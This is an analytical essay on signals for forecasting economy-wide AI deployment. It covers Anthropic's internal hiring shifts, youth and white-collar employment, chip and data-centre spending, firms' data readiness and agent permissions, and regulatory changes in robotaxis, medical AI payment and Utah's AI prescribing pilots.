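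Output did rise. Engineers were saving about five times as many changes to the company's code as six months earlier, sales staff closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters wrote much more code afterward, and the company was no more likely to delete or reverse code written by agents than code written by people. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random, and that more code isn't necessarily better for the business. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the company.

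Human attention became the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents spent 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. Hochstein lists how long an employee reading 250 words a minute would need to read everything their agents write in a week.

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
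|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer can't read 424 hours of text in a 168-hour week, so engineers have to decide what to check and what to trust. The share of agent sessions that employees used to manage agents, for example by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10 to 22 percent. One engineer set up an agent to sort requests from other agents.

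Hiring changed accordingly, with managers now putting more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. In an April survey, about a third of the managers of machine-learning engineers and a fifth of the managers of software engineers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. Junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff.

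The number of junior technical staff at Anthropic probably rose by more than 80 percent over the past year, even though their share of technical staff fell by a third. The company tripled in size, while technical staff slipped from 61 to 56 percent of the total. At those rates, a technical department of 100 people with 21 juniors would have grown to about 275 people with 39 juniors.

Employees with at least a year at the company were also 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. One team that used to write short text for the website gave that work to AI and began writing instructions and tests for Claude. Meetings took up 20 percent more of the median employee's time than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

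### How far an AI developer can stand for other firms

Anthropic's speed is a poor guide to other firms. Its staff know the models unusually well, and one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Much of the work is programming, where automated tests can catch many errors before a person reviews the code, whereas an insurer has no equivalent test for a wrongful refusal.

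Growth also made restructuring easier, because a company that triples in size can change its mix of staff through hiring alone. If a company of constant size replaces 10 percent of its staff each year and the junior share of its hires falls from 27 to 9 percent, the junior share of its workforce falls by at most 1.8 points in the first year. At Anthropic, it fell by 7 points in roughly a year and a half. An established company has to dismiss or retrain people to change its mix of staff as fast.

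Anthropic also sells the technology. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report shortly before the company's expected stock-market listing. This conflict of interest casts more doubt on Anthropic's choice of measures than on its hiring figures, since reporting fewer junior jobs is awkward publicity.

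The order of events may carry over to other companies better than the speed. At Anthropic, agents took over routine tasks, checking their work became the constraint, and managers then changed whom they hired. Wilmers and two of the same co-authors interviewed people at outside companies, who also complained that they had more AI output than they could review.

The dates also suggest a minimum delay between the release of an AI tool and changes in hiring. Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, shortly before March 2025. The company's adverts for junior technical jobs fell most sharply from December 2025, and by April 2026 its engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. The company that makes the tool therefore took about nine months to a year to change its hiring. Most other firms will probably take longer, although one that starts with today's models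 could skip some of the learning.

An outsider could have seen the change at Anthropic as it happened by counting job adverts, but the same count across the economy is harder to interpret.

### White-collar and young workers

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios (2026) reports in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to firms hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

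Young workers seem to have lost the most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. An Anthropic paper from March, described by TechInformed, estimated that the rate at which people of that age started exposed jobs had fallen 14 percent since 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, and some of those not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, thought AI was not yet having a significant effect on the American labour market as a whole.

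Higher interest rates could have produced much of this pattern even without AI. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent by the summer of 2023, and ChatGPT came out in the middle of that rise. Companies that depend on investors to fund future growth, including many software firms, had good reason to cut hiring first. Software jobs are also near the top of most lists of jobs exposed to AI. By one measure that Anthropic uses, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs.

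A cut in hiring reduces the number of young employees proportionally more than the number of older ones, even when firms treat all ages alike. Suppose a company has 100 employees aged 22 to 25 and 900 older ones. Each year a quarter of the young group turn 26 and another 15 percent leave, while 10 percent of the older group leave. The company stays the same size by hiring 40 young people and 65 older ones a year. If it halves both numbers because borrowing has become expensive, after one year the young group is 20 percent smaller and the older group about 4 percent smaller.

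| | Before | After two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young employees | 100 | 68 | −32% |
| Older employees | 900 | 833 | −7% |
| Young share of new hires | 38% | 38% | None |

When the company freezes hiring uniformly across ages, its employment of young workers falls more than four times as fast in percentage terms as its employment of older workers, although it has no preference for older workers and uses no AI. Workers leave the young group when they turn 26, so the group's size depends more on new hiring. A uniform freeze doesn't change the age mix of new hires, which makes that mix a better indicator than the age mix of employees.

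Even the hiring mix can be misleading. When many experienced people are looking for work, a firm can fill a junior post with one of them. A firm that hired too many graduates in 2021 and 2022 may need few new ones for several years.

American white-collar employment in April 2023 still included the extra workers firms had hired during the boom, so counting from that month exaggerates the loss. Over-hiring would not explain why employment is 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, since shedding those workers should only bring it back to that trend. The shortfall could instead reflect high interest rates, AI, or a trend that was already slowing.

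Canadian evidence suggests caution in attributing hiring declines to AI. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. If, for illustration, it had fallen by 20 percent in exposed jobs and 15 percent in the others, AI could account for only about 5 points of the fall in exposed jobs, and even those might reflect differences between industries.

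### Layoffs against hiring mix

A layoff announcement is a weak signal of AI deployment. Blaming AI for job cuts makes a company look modern to investors, which sounds better than admitting to weak sales or overhiring. Although layoffs are expensive, attributing them to AI costs nothing extra. The company can also rehire later or pass the work to contractors.

Counting layoffs also misses many real cases of restructuring. A company that loses 10 percent of its staff each year to resignations and retirement can shrink by that much by not replacing them, without announcing anything. In the Census supplement, about 2 percent of AI-using firms, or less than half a percent of all firms, reported cutting jobs because of AI. The companies Anthropic interviewed likewise described few layoffs but less hiring.

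A lasting change in the hiring mix should be more reliable. Firms have less reason to fake it for investors, and a firm that needs junior staff will run short of them if it keeps faking the change. Job adverts also appear within days, though employers can make the mix seem to change by renaming junior jobs.

The data only partly support this. They suggest that reduced hiring comes before layoffs, but the Canadian figures show that a fall in youth hiring is not specific to AI. A forecaster could make the signal more specific by counting a fall in the junior share of *hires* only if it is larger in firms that use AI heavily than in similar firms that don't, and only if it lasts after overall hiring recovers. If junior hiring recovers along with overall hiring, interest rates or past over-hiring probably caused the fall. Until overall hiring recovers, the American figures should change a forecast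 only slightly.

Even a real fall in junior hiring might not indicate transformative deployment. If junior staff account for 8 percent of a company's wage bill and AI replaces half of them, the company gets a one-time cut of 4 percent in its wage bill, and the rest of the organization may carry on as before. Industrial robots reduced employment in the most exposed American towns without any acceleration in national growth.

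### Management layers

A drop in the number of management layers would be a more specific sign of restructuring than a drop in junior staff, because removing a layer changes who makes decisions. The number of layers depends on how many people each manager can supervise. A company with 4,096 front-line staff and 8 people under each manager needs four layers of 512, 64, 8 and 1, or 585 managers in total. If AI takes over enough reporting and scheduling for each manager to supervise 16 people, the company needs three layers of 256, 16 and 1, or 273 managers in total.

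Companies rarely publish their organization charts, so outsiders have to use the ratio of managers to other staff in occupational surveys. That ratio also falls during ordinary cost-cutting. Job titles make it less reliable, particularly if firms start to call people managers because they supervise AI agents.

New companies may show how AI changes organizational structure earlier than established ones, because they have no existing structure to dismantle. North Carolina cotton mills followed a similar pattern, with new mills opening on electric power while older ones kept steam. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning (2026), who found that start-ups built around AI are smaller, flatter and more reliant on engineers than comparable firms. Many of these start-ups also sell AI, so they are a better guide to other software companies than to insurers. A forecaster would learn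 more from new insurers, law firms and wholesalers that have fewer managers than their established rivals, even as they grow.

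## Tracking data and computing infrastructure

An AI agent can't settle a motor claim unless it can find the policy, read the repair estimate and record a decision. First, the insurer has to link its databases, clean its records and decide what the agent may change. These are complementary investments. Technology companies are also buying chips and building data centres so they can sell AI to the insurer. People often call both kinds of spending "AI infrastructure", but the suppliers are investing in the technology itself. Their spending is also much larger and easier to count, so it gets most of the attention.

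### What the suppliers are spending

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Sales to data centres made up $107.6 billion of this. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), the company expects revenue to grow by about 75 percent in its next financial year.

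secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the data-centre sales into two groups. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises together bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Forecasters would like to know how much of the second figure came from ordinary firms building their own systems, but it also includes companies that buy chips only to rent them out.

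The four largest spenders buy many of these chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their capital spending, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) covers Microsoft's latest quarter.

| Company | July to September 2026 ($bn) | Company's forecast for 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |
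| Total | 210.2 | 720–740 |

The quarterly total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend a trillion dollars in 2027. The figures are only a rough measure of AI investment. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of its total, and the rest includes things like warehouses. The figures can also understate AI investment. Meta is paying only 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects and will lease the buildings later, so most of that cost may never appear in its capital spending.

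A forecaster also shouldn't count Nvidia's sales and the cloud companies' spending as two signals, because much of the money is the same.

Electricity use provides a physical check. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. Use by data centres built for AI rose by 50 percent. In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, and by November it expected about 1,000 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The higher projection implies growth of about 16 percent a year, slightly slower than in 2025.

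### Why supplier spending says little about users

Suppliers have to build computing capacity before customers use it, so their spending depends on the sales they expect. Meta told investors that its AI model, Muse, is expensive to run but should become profitable once costs have fallen more than tenfold and revenue has grown. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. These companies are well informed and are spending heavily on the demand they expect, but a forecast of demand in 2029 doesn't show that a customer such as an insurer has changed anything in 2026.

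Some of the capacity also goes to training new models. Suppose a company runs 60,000 chips to train models and 40,000 to serve customers. If it buys another 50,000 for training, its computing capacity grows by half while its customers use as much AI as before. Companies seldom publish the split between training and serving customers.

Demand for computing seems to be real. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that it still exceeded supply, an important difference from the idle optical fibre of the late 1990s. But AI developers rent a lot of this capacity themselves, and busy chips could be answering simple questions or running a rebuilt claims process.

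Spending also changes for reasons unrelated to users. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. The IEA says that data centres have become too expensive for technology companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so growth will depend partly on market sentiment. Over the past year, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell by 70 percent to $62 billion. When Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported its results in October, its shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. If investors forced companies like these to spend less, a forecaster could easily mistake the cut for a collapse in deployment.

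Electricity figures are harder still to interpret. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. With a tenfold fall, a twelvefold rise in the number of tasks would increase electricity use by only 20 percent. The type of task matters even more. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use, but some agent tasks take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than such a query. A few thousand software companies running agents all day could therefore raise electricity demand more than chatbots in every office in the world.

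Announced projects are the least reliable of the supplier figures. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports the IEA's finding that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. If they ran constantly, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres did in 2025. The IEA doesn't expect every planned project to go ahead. Among American data-centre projects that plan to generate their own power from gas, only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building.

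### What factories had before they used AI

The best evidence on users' own systems comes from a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American factories. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent used any AI in 2021. Their earlier working paper, which also provides the evidence on factories' early losses, compares AI with older digital tools in the same plants.

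| Technology | Factories with any use | Average intensity of use |
|---|---|---|
| Information in digital form | 91% | 64% |
| Descriptive analytics, such as dashboards | 73% | 52% |
| Predictive analytics, such as statistical sales forecasts | 65% | 30% |
| AI | 23% | 8% |

Almost every factory had digital data, so having it does little to predict which factories will use AI. At most a quarter of the factories with such data used AI, and at most 35 percent used predictive analytics.

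McElheran and colleagues then asked which technologies went with more AI use in factories of similar size, industry and workforce education. Factories that relied one standard deviation more on predictive analytics used 0.39 standard deviations more AI, on average. Spending on cloud computing also went with more AI use, but on-site computers and servers did not. Factories that relied more on dashboards and summary statistics used slightly less AI, other things equal.

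This suggests that total IT spending is a poor signal for forecasters, since a factory can add to it by replacing office computers without getting any closer to using AI. A factory that already plans its output from statistical forecasts has presumably organized its data and scheduling around predictions, so it has less to change when a better prediction method becomes available.

A factory's earlier productivity did not predict its use of AI, which makes it less likely that cloud spending and AI use go together simply because good factories buy more of everything. A bigger problem is that the survey measured both at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Some factories may have moved to the cloud because their AI supplier required it. The AI in these factories also predates ChatGPT, and a system that reads emails and contracts needs different data.

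About 43 percent of factory managers named cost as a barrier to AI, 28 percent said they could not find a use for it, and 12 percent said they lacked expertise, so lack of data doesn't seem to have been their main worry. But cost could include preparing data, and a manager who has never linked the plant's records may not know what AI could do with them.

The level of adoption is much less certain than these patterns. NCSES's *Companies using artificial intelligence, by industry* summarizes another official survey for the same year, in which 95.2 percent of manufacturing companies did not use AI. The remaining 4.8 percent is about a fifth of the 23 percent reported for factories. This survey counted companies, while the factory survey counted plants, many of which belong to large firms. The definition of AI matters too, since a narrower one cuts the factory figure from 23 to 13 percent.

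### Evidence since 2025

Recent evidence on users' data systems is much weaker. The IEA notes that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often or how deeply people use AI around the world. The available evidence comes mostly from suppliers or covers only one industry.

Energy companies surveyed by the IEA, for example, named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI, and also reported fragmented data and worries about privacy and cybersecurity. An electricity company may have decades of equipment records that no AI system can use because each generation of meters stored them differently.

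The IEA reports that major model providers had three times as many active users and five times as much revenue after a year, so revenue per active user rose by about two-thirds. We would expect this increase if firms were moving from occasional chat to heavier use. But it would also happen if more consumers started paying for subscriptions or if a few software companies ran far more coding agents, so on its own it is modest evidence of that shift.

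Amazon claims to see a more direct link. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that when customers spend more on AI, they also use more of its core services, such as storage and ordinary computing, and that this link should strengthen as more AI projects move into everyday use. This is plausible, since an insurer that connects an agent to its claims records needs somewhere to store them. But Amazon published no figures that would allow a check, and it has good reason to tell investors that AI spending brings in other business.

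The Census Bureau's figures are less encouraging, although they are older. In the winter of 2023–24, few AI-using firms had recently changed how they managed data.

There is even less evidence on agents inside core business systems, and it comes mainly from AI developers and their customers. OpenAI's data on Codex are the most detailed, but they only cover what people do with one tool. They don't measure, for example, how many insurers let an agent approve a payment.

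### Better signals from users

What an agent is allowed to do is more informative than how many people have access to one. At an insurer, for example, an assessor might at first paste a claim into a chat window, which requires no investment by the company. Next, the insurer could link its three databases and decide who may see medical records, so that the system can read claims directly. The system could then draft decisions inside the claims software for an assessor to approve. Finally, it could settle claims below $2,000 on its own, but the insurer would need payment permissions, a log of every action, and a way to reverse mistakes.

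Each step costs more than the previous one and is harder to fake. For example, an insurer that lets an agent issue payments will lose money if its records are wrong. The most useful question an official survey could ask is whether any AI system can change records or make payments without a person approving each action.

Until survey data on this exist, forecasters could use the share of a firm's AI spending that goes to AI running inside its business systems. Suppose an insurer pays $180,000 a year for 500 chat accounts at $30 a month each, and $200,000 a year to process 400,000 claims at $0.50 each. The share would be about 53 percent. If the insurer were only testing the claims system on 40,000 claims, the share would be 10 percent.

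Model prices keep falling, which distorts this measure. If the price per claim halves, the share drops from 53 to 36 percent even though the insurer processes as many claims as before. Counting claims avoids this problem. Counting the text that models process is less reliable, because a newer model may write much more to handle the same claim.

| Signal | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
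| Share of AI spending inside business systems | Model companies' occasional studies of their customers | Falling prices lower it, and a software company that resells AI looks like a firm using it |
| Paid AI use per firm | Payment companies' data on their business customers | Customers of payment companies may be younger and more technical than most firms |
| Growth in ordinary cloud services | Cloud companies' quarterly results | AI developers rent capacity too, and companies choose which services to group together |
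| Changes in how firms manage data for AI | Census Bureau supplements | Long gaps between rounds, and a firm can tick the box for a small change |
| Agents that can act without approval | No regular official survey yet | A firm may grant the permission and rarely use it |

Vendors' surveys need particular care. Reliamag, a trade site, warns that firms test generative AI much more often than they deploy it, so a survey that combines the two can produce almost any figure. It says the claim that 95 percent of manufacturers have adopted AI hides the gap between intending to use it and using it. By comparison, it cites a 2024 Deloitte survey of very large manufacturers that found 29 percent using AI at the facility level. A company that sells software for connecting agents to databases will also tend to survey people who already want to connect them.

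### How both kinds do on the five tests

Supplier spending is the easier of the two to judge. The investments are expensive and hard to reverse, and companies report them within weeks of the end of each quarter. They also have to come before large-scale use, since the chips must be built before agents can run on them. The power stations that American utilities built before the 1920s similarly helped to predict electrification while access was the main constraint. If Microsoft is right that demand exceeds supply, access still partly constrains AI.

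The four companies' spending is a poor indicator because it produces too many false alarms. It grows fast year after year, as computer spending did before 1995, so its growth doesn't show when transformative deployment will happen. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and they now expect to spend about three times that in 2026. A forecaster who treated rapid growth as the signal would have seen it in every recent year. Even a generous likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise a 10 percent probability of transformative deployment to less than 12 percent.

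A fall in supplier spending would be weak evidence too, as it was after the dot-com crash.

Supplier figures are more useful for ruling out forecasts. The IEA expects AI data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030. If energy per task fell tenfold just once by then, they could handle 30 times as many tasks of the same kind. That would be plenty for chat, but perhaps too little for a forecast that agents using a thousand times as much energy per task will do most office work by 2030.

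The user-side signals vary more in quality. Cloud migration is an early signal, since firms have to move their data before agents can use it, and it is easy to track because cloud companies report their revenue every quarter. But firms moved to the cloud throughout the 2010s while productivity grew slowly, so a forecaster in 2015 who took migration as a sign of imminent acceleration would have been wrong. Part of that spending may still raise productivity through AI.

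Permission for agents to act is the most specific signal and the hardest to fake. It is also the newest, so no one knows how often firms grant it and gain nothing, or how long any gains take to appear. Slow publication could also make the data arrive too late to give advance notice. The factory survey's data describe 2021, but the researchers' working paper is dated December 2025. If productivity gains follow permissions by 31 months, the time company-wide software took to show its first benefits, a survey published that slowly would report the permissions more than a year after the gains had begun.

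## Tracking regulatory adaptation

An insurer that has cleaned its records and set up payment permissions may still need a change in the law before an AI agent can settle claims on its own. Some American states license the people who adjust insurance claims, and every state restricts who may prescribe drugs. Relaxing such a rule is a complementary investment. State regulation of electric utilities was also one, because it helped cheap power reach small factories.

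Governments also regulate the companies that build AI, for example by requiring them to publish safety plans. These laws don't allow companies that use AI, such as insurers, to do anything new, so they aren't complementary investments. They may still be a sign that legislators expect AI to have large effects.

Legal permission matters only where the law holds firms back. The companies Anthropic interviewed seldom named regulation as an obstacle, but the interviews would not cover any use that the law forbids outright, because no company would have started it. The law forbids many uses in driving and medicine, for example, and the rules in both fields have recently changed.

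### Driverless taxis

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in the United States may need both state and federal permission. States decide whether a car may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and some also decide whether the company may charge. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle standards, which were written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals.

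Waymo's cars still have steering wheels, so the state's permission was what counted. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports commission data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Approval therefore came about three years before large-scale use.

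On the same day in 2023, the commission gave the same permission to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. That October one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along the road, and the state suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Only one of the two permits led to a large service, so in these cases a permit alone did not reliably predict large-scale deployment.

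The order was different at Zoox, an Amazon company, where people rode for free before regulators approved paid rides. Its car has no steering wheel, so it doesn't meet the federal standards. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that more than half a million people had ridden in Zoox vehicles by July 2026. NHTSA then granted the company an exemption to charge for rides, the first in the US for such a car according to *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026).

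The exemption is too small to support a national service. Funk gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles over two years, while Popa gives it as 2,500 a year, the limit in federal law. Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year. Waymo reportedly plans to go from about 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Adding those 16,000 cars at 2,500 a year would take more than six years. NHTSA says it is also writing permanent performance requirements for driverless vehicles. These would be a much stronger signal than the exemption because a manufacturer could plan a factory around them.

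Regulatory permission no longer seems to be the main limit on Waymo's growth. In September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up, Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. This brought the service to 14 cities, by the count in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Growth now depends on buying cars and hiring people to assist them remotely. Once a rule has changed, a forecaster learns more from the number of paid rides than from further permits. Rides are also a better measure than miles, since Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

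Even a very successful robotaxi industry would be a small part of the economy for years. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger 2026) suggests that Waymo may give 4 million rides a month across the country. At an assumed average fare of $20, its yearly revenue would be about $960 million, or 0.003 percent of American output. With five times as many cars and rides, it would be 0.016 percent. Driverless taxis therefore show how legal permission works, but they are weak evidence about whether the economy as a whole is about to speed up.

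### Medicine: clearances, codes and payments

Health care is far larger, and its regulators publish more. Usually, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a new AI diagnostic tool for sale, the American Medical Association may create a billing code for the service, and insurers decide whether to pay and how much. The number of tools falls quickly from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Count | Date |
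|---|---|---|
| AI devices authorized by the FDA | 1,614 | September 2026 |
| Of these, devices that use generative AI | 0 | September 2026 |
| Billing codes related to AI | 43 | From January 2027 |
| AI services billed for a group of 16 million privately insured adults | 6,939 | 2023 |

The device counts come from The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), which gives the previous year's total as 1,451. The American Medical Association (AMA) added 10 of the 43 codes in its latest revision. Authorized devices now outnumber codes by about 38 to 1, although many devices don't need their own code because they only speed up a service that doctors already bill for.

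Clearances are a poor signal of deployment because the developer pays for the application and hospitals can ignore the result. Clearances also don't show that patients benefit, since few cleared devices have been tested on patient outcomes (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched insurance claims for 11 AI services that had billing codes. Annual uses rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, or about 83 percent a year, but only about one patient in 1,900 received any of the services over the six years. Three-quarters of the 14,133 uses were of a single service, which calculates from a heart scan how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow.

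One of those ten involves a system, authorized by the FDA in 2018, that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and reports a result without a doctor's interpretation. Doctors have had a standard billing code for this since 2021, but its use was still rare among patients with diabetes at the end of 2023. Authorization and a billing code were not enough to make it common, though the claims exclude Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and miss AI that hospitals install without billing for it.

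### Why payment says more

A hospital changes its plans when it knows how much it will be paid for a service, and a billing code only identifies the service. Suppose a hospital spends $400,000 to connect an AI tool to its scanners, redesign the workflow and train staff, and expects the system to last five years, for an average cost of $80,000 a year. If each scan costs $40 to process and insurers pay $90, the hospital breaks even at 80,000 ÷ 50, or 1,600 scans a year. If insurers pay nothing, it breaks even only if the tool saves enough staff time.

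Hospitals seem to consider payment when deciding whether to adopt AI. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* lists workflow redesign, training, cybersecurity and monitoring among the costs beyond the licence, and reports that health systems consistently name the lack of direct payment as a key barrier. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites the Bipartisan Policy Center's finding that health systems have favoured AI for administrative work because its financial benefits are more reliable.

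Medicare has started to change this. In July 2026 it proposed a payment category called "Software as a Medical Service". *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* (Becker's) describes this as Medicare's first attempt at a standard payment structure for such software. Medicare adopted the category in a payment rule in November, though officials are still working out what some AI services are worth. That month they also published a roadmap that proposes paying for results in chronic disease management, prevention and screening.

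The form of payment matters as much as the amount. Most American health care is still paid for by the visit or procedure. Suppose a clinic receives $100 and spends $80 per visit, and sees a patient four times a year until AI monitoring makes two of those visits unnecessary. The table leaves out the cost of the AI.

| | Four visits | Two visits plus AI | Change in clinic's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
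| Paid $100 per visit | $80 | $40 | −$40 |
| Paid $400 per patient per year | $80 | $240 | +$160 |

A clinic paid by the visit has a reason to leave its work as it is, because the same technology loses money under that payment rule and makes money under another. If hospitals are paid a fee for each use of AI, they may add an AI analysis to every scan and bill for it without using any less labour. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that current payment models hold back valuable uses of AI and raise costs where hospitals adopt it. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to payments for results than to fees per use.

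Cuts to Medicare payment rates could eventually provide an even better signal, though an unintended one. Bettelheim notes that AI may leave Medicare paying rates that assume more of a doctor's labour than a service now needs. If officials cut a rate for that reason, they would be confirming that the work had changed. They also cut rates to save money, so the stated reason for a cut would matter.

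Payment can also come before clearance. Medicare's ACCESS pilot pays digital health companies for some kinds of chronic care, and Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA unveil a digital health pilot for chronic conditions* describes an FDA pilot that lets companies use certain devices in ACCESS before the FDA has authorized them. Anyone tracking only authorized devices would learn of these late.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

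Utah has gone furthest in letting AI make a decision that the law reserves for clinicians. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. Deseret News reported on January 6, 2026 that the office had approved a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The state relaxed its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

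In October Utah added a pilot for first prescriptions. Nolla Health's app can prescribe adults creams and other topical acne treatments from a list approved in advance. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, and the system then prescribes alone, with a doctor reviewing its decisions daily for the next 500 patients and a sample weekly after that. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

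The last stage, in which doctors check only a sample of prescriptions, is the most important one to track. If checking a prescription takes a doctor two minutes, checking 1,000 takes about 33 hours, whether the doctor does it before or after the patient gets the medicine. Checking 5 percent of them takes less than two hours. Until a pilot reaches sampling, it may change who is legally responsible without saving much work. Doctronic's doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, six months after launch.

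These pilots are also easy to approve and end. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the Doctronic programme in March. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the board's head had learned of the programme from the news. Its list of 190 drugs included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. The state continued the programme but removed several drugs from the list.

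Federal law could stop the pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's app may count as a medical device. The FDA has not authorized any AI chatbot, although it has indicated it will take a hands-off approach for now.

A permanent law would be a better signal than a waiver, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Perrone reports that many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that a co-founder of the software company Palantir set up. Bills that share a template are closer to one signal than to several independent ones, and they are better evidence of what a lobbying group wants than of what doctors are ready to do. Passing a bill would be a stronger signal than introducing one, particularly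 in a large state, since Utah has only about 1 percent of the American population.

### Liability and the insurers

The roadmap leaves open who pays for mistakes when AI acts without a clinician. That uncertainty alone can stop deployment. Suppose an AI renewal saves $8 of a doctor's time, and one renewal in 20,000 causes harm that costs $100,000, an average of $5 per renewal. If it is clear whether the clinic or the developer bears the cost, the renewal still saves $3. If nobody knows which of them a court will blame, each may set aside the full $5. Together they set aside $10, more than the renewal saves, even though the AI is just as safe.

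A law that settles who is liable can allow uses of AI that were already worthwhile to go ahead. It is also better evidence of serious intent than a regulatory sandbox, because it shifts costs from one group to another and is therefore hard to pass without opposition.

Private insurers write their own rules. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. But in 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses from underperforming AI tools through a start-up called Armilla. An exclusion may only mean that the insurer has too little data to set a price. Even so, a company whose policy excludes AI bears the risk itself, and a cautious one will keep a person overseeing the AI.

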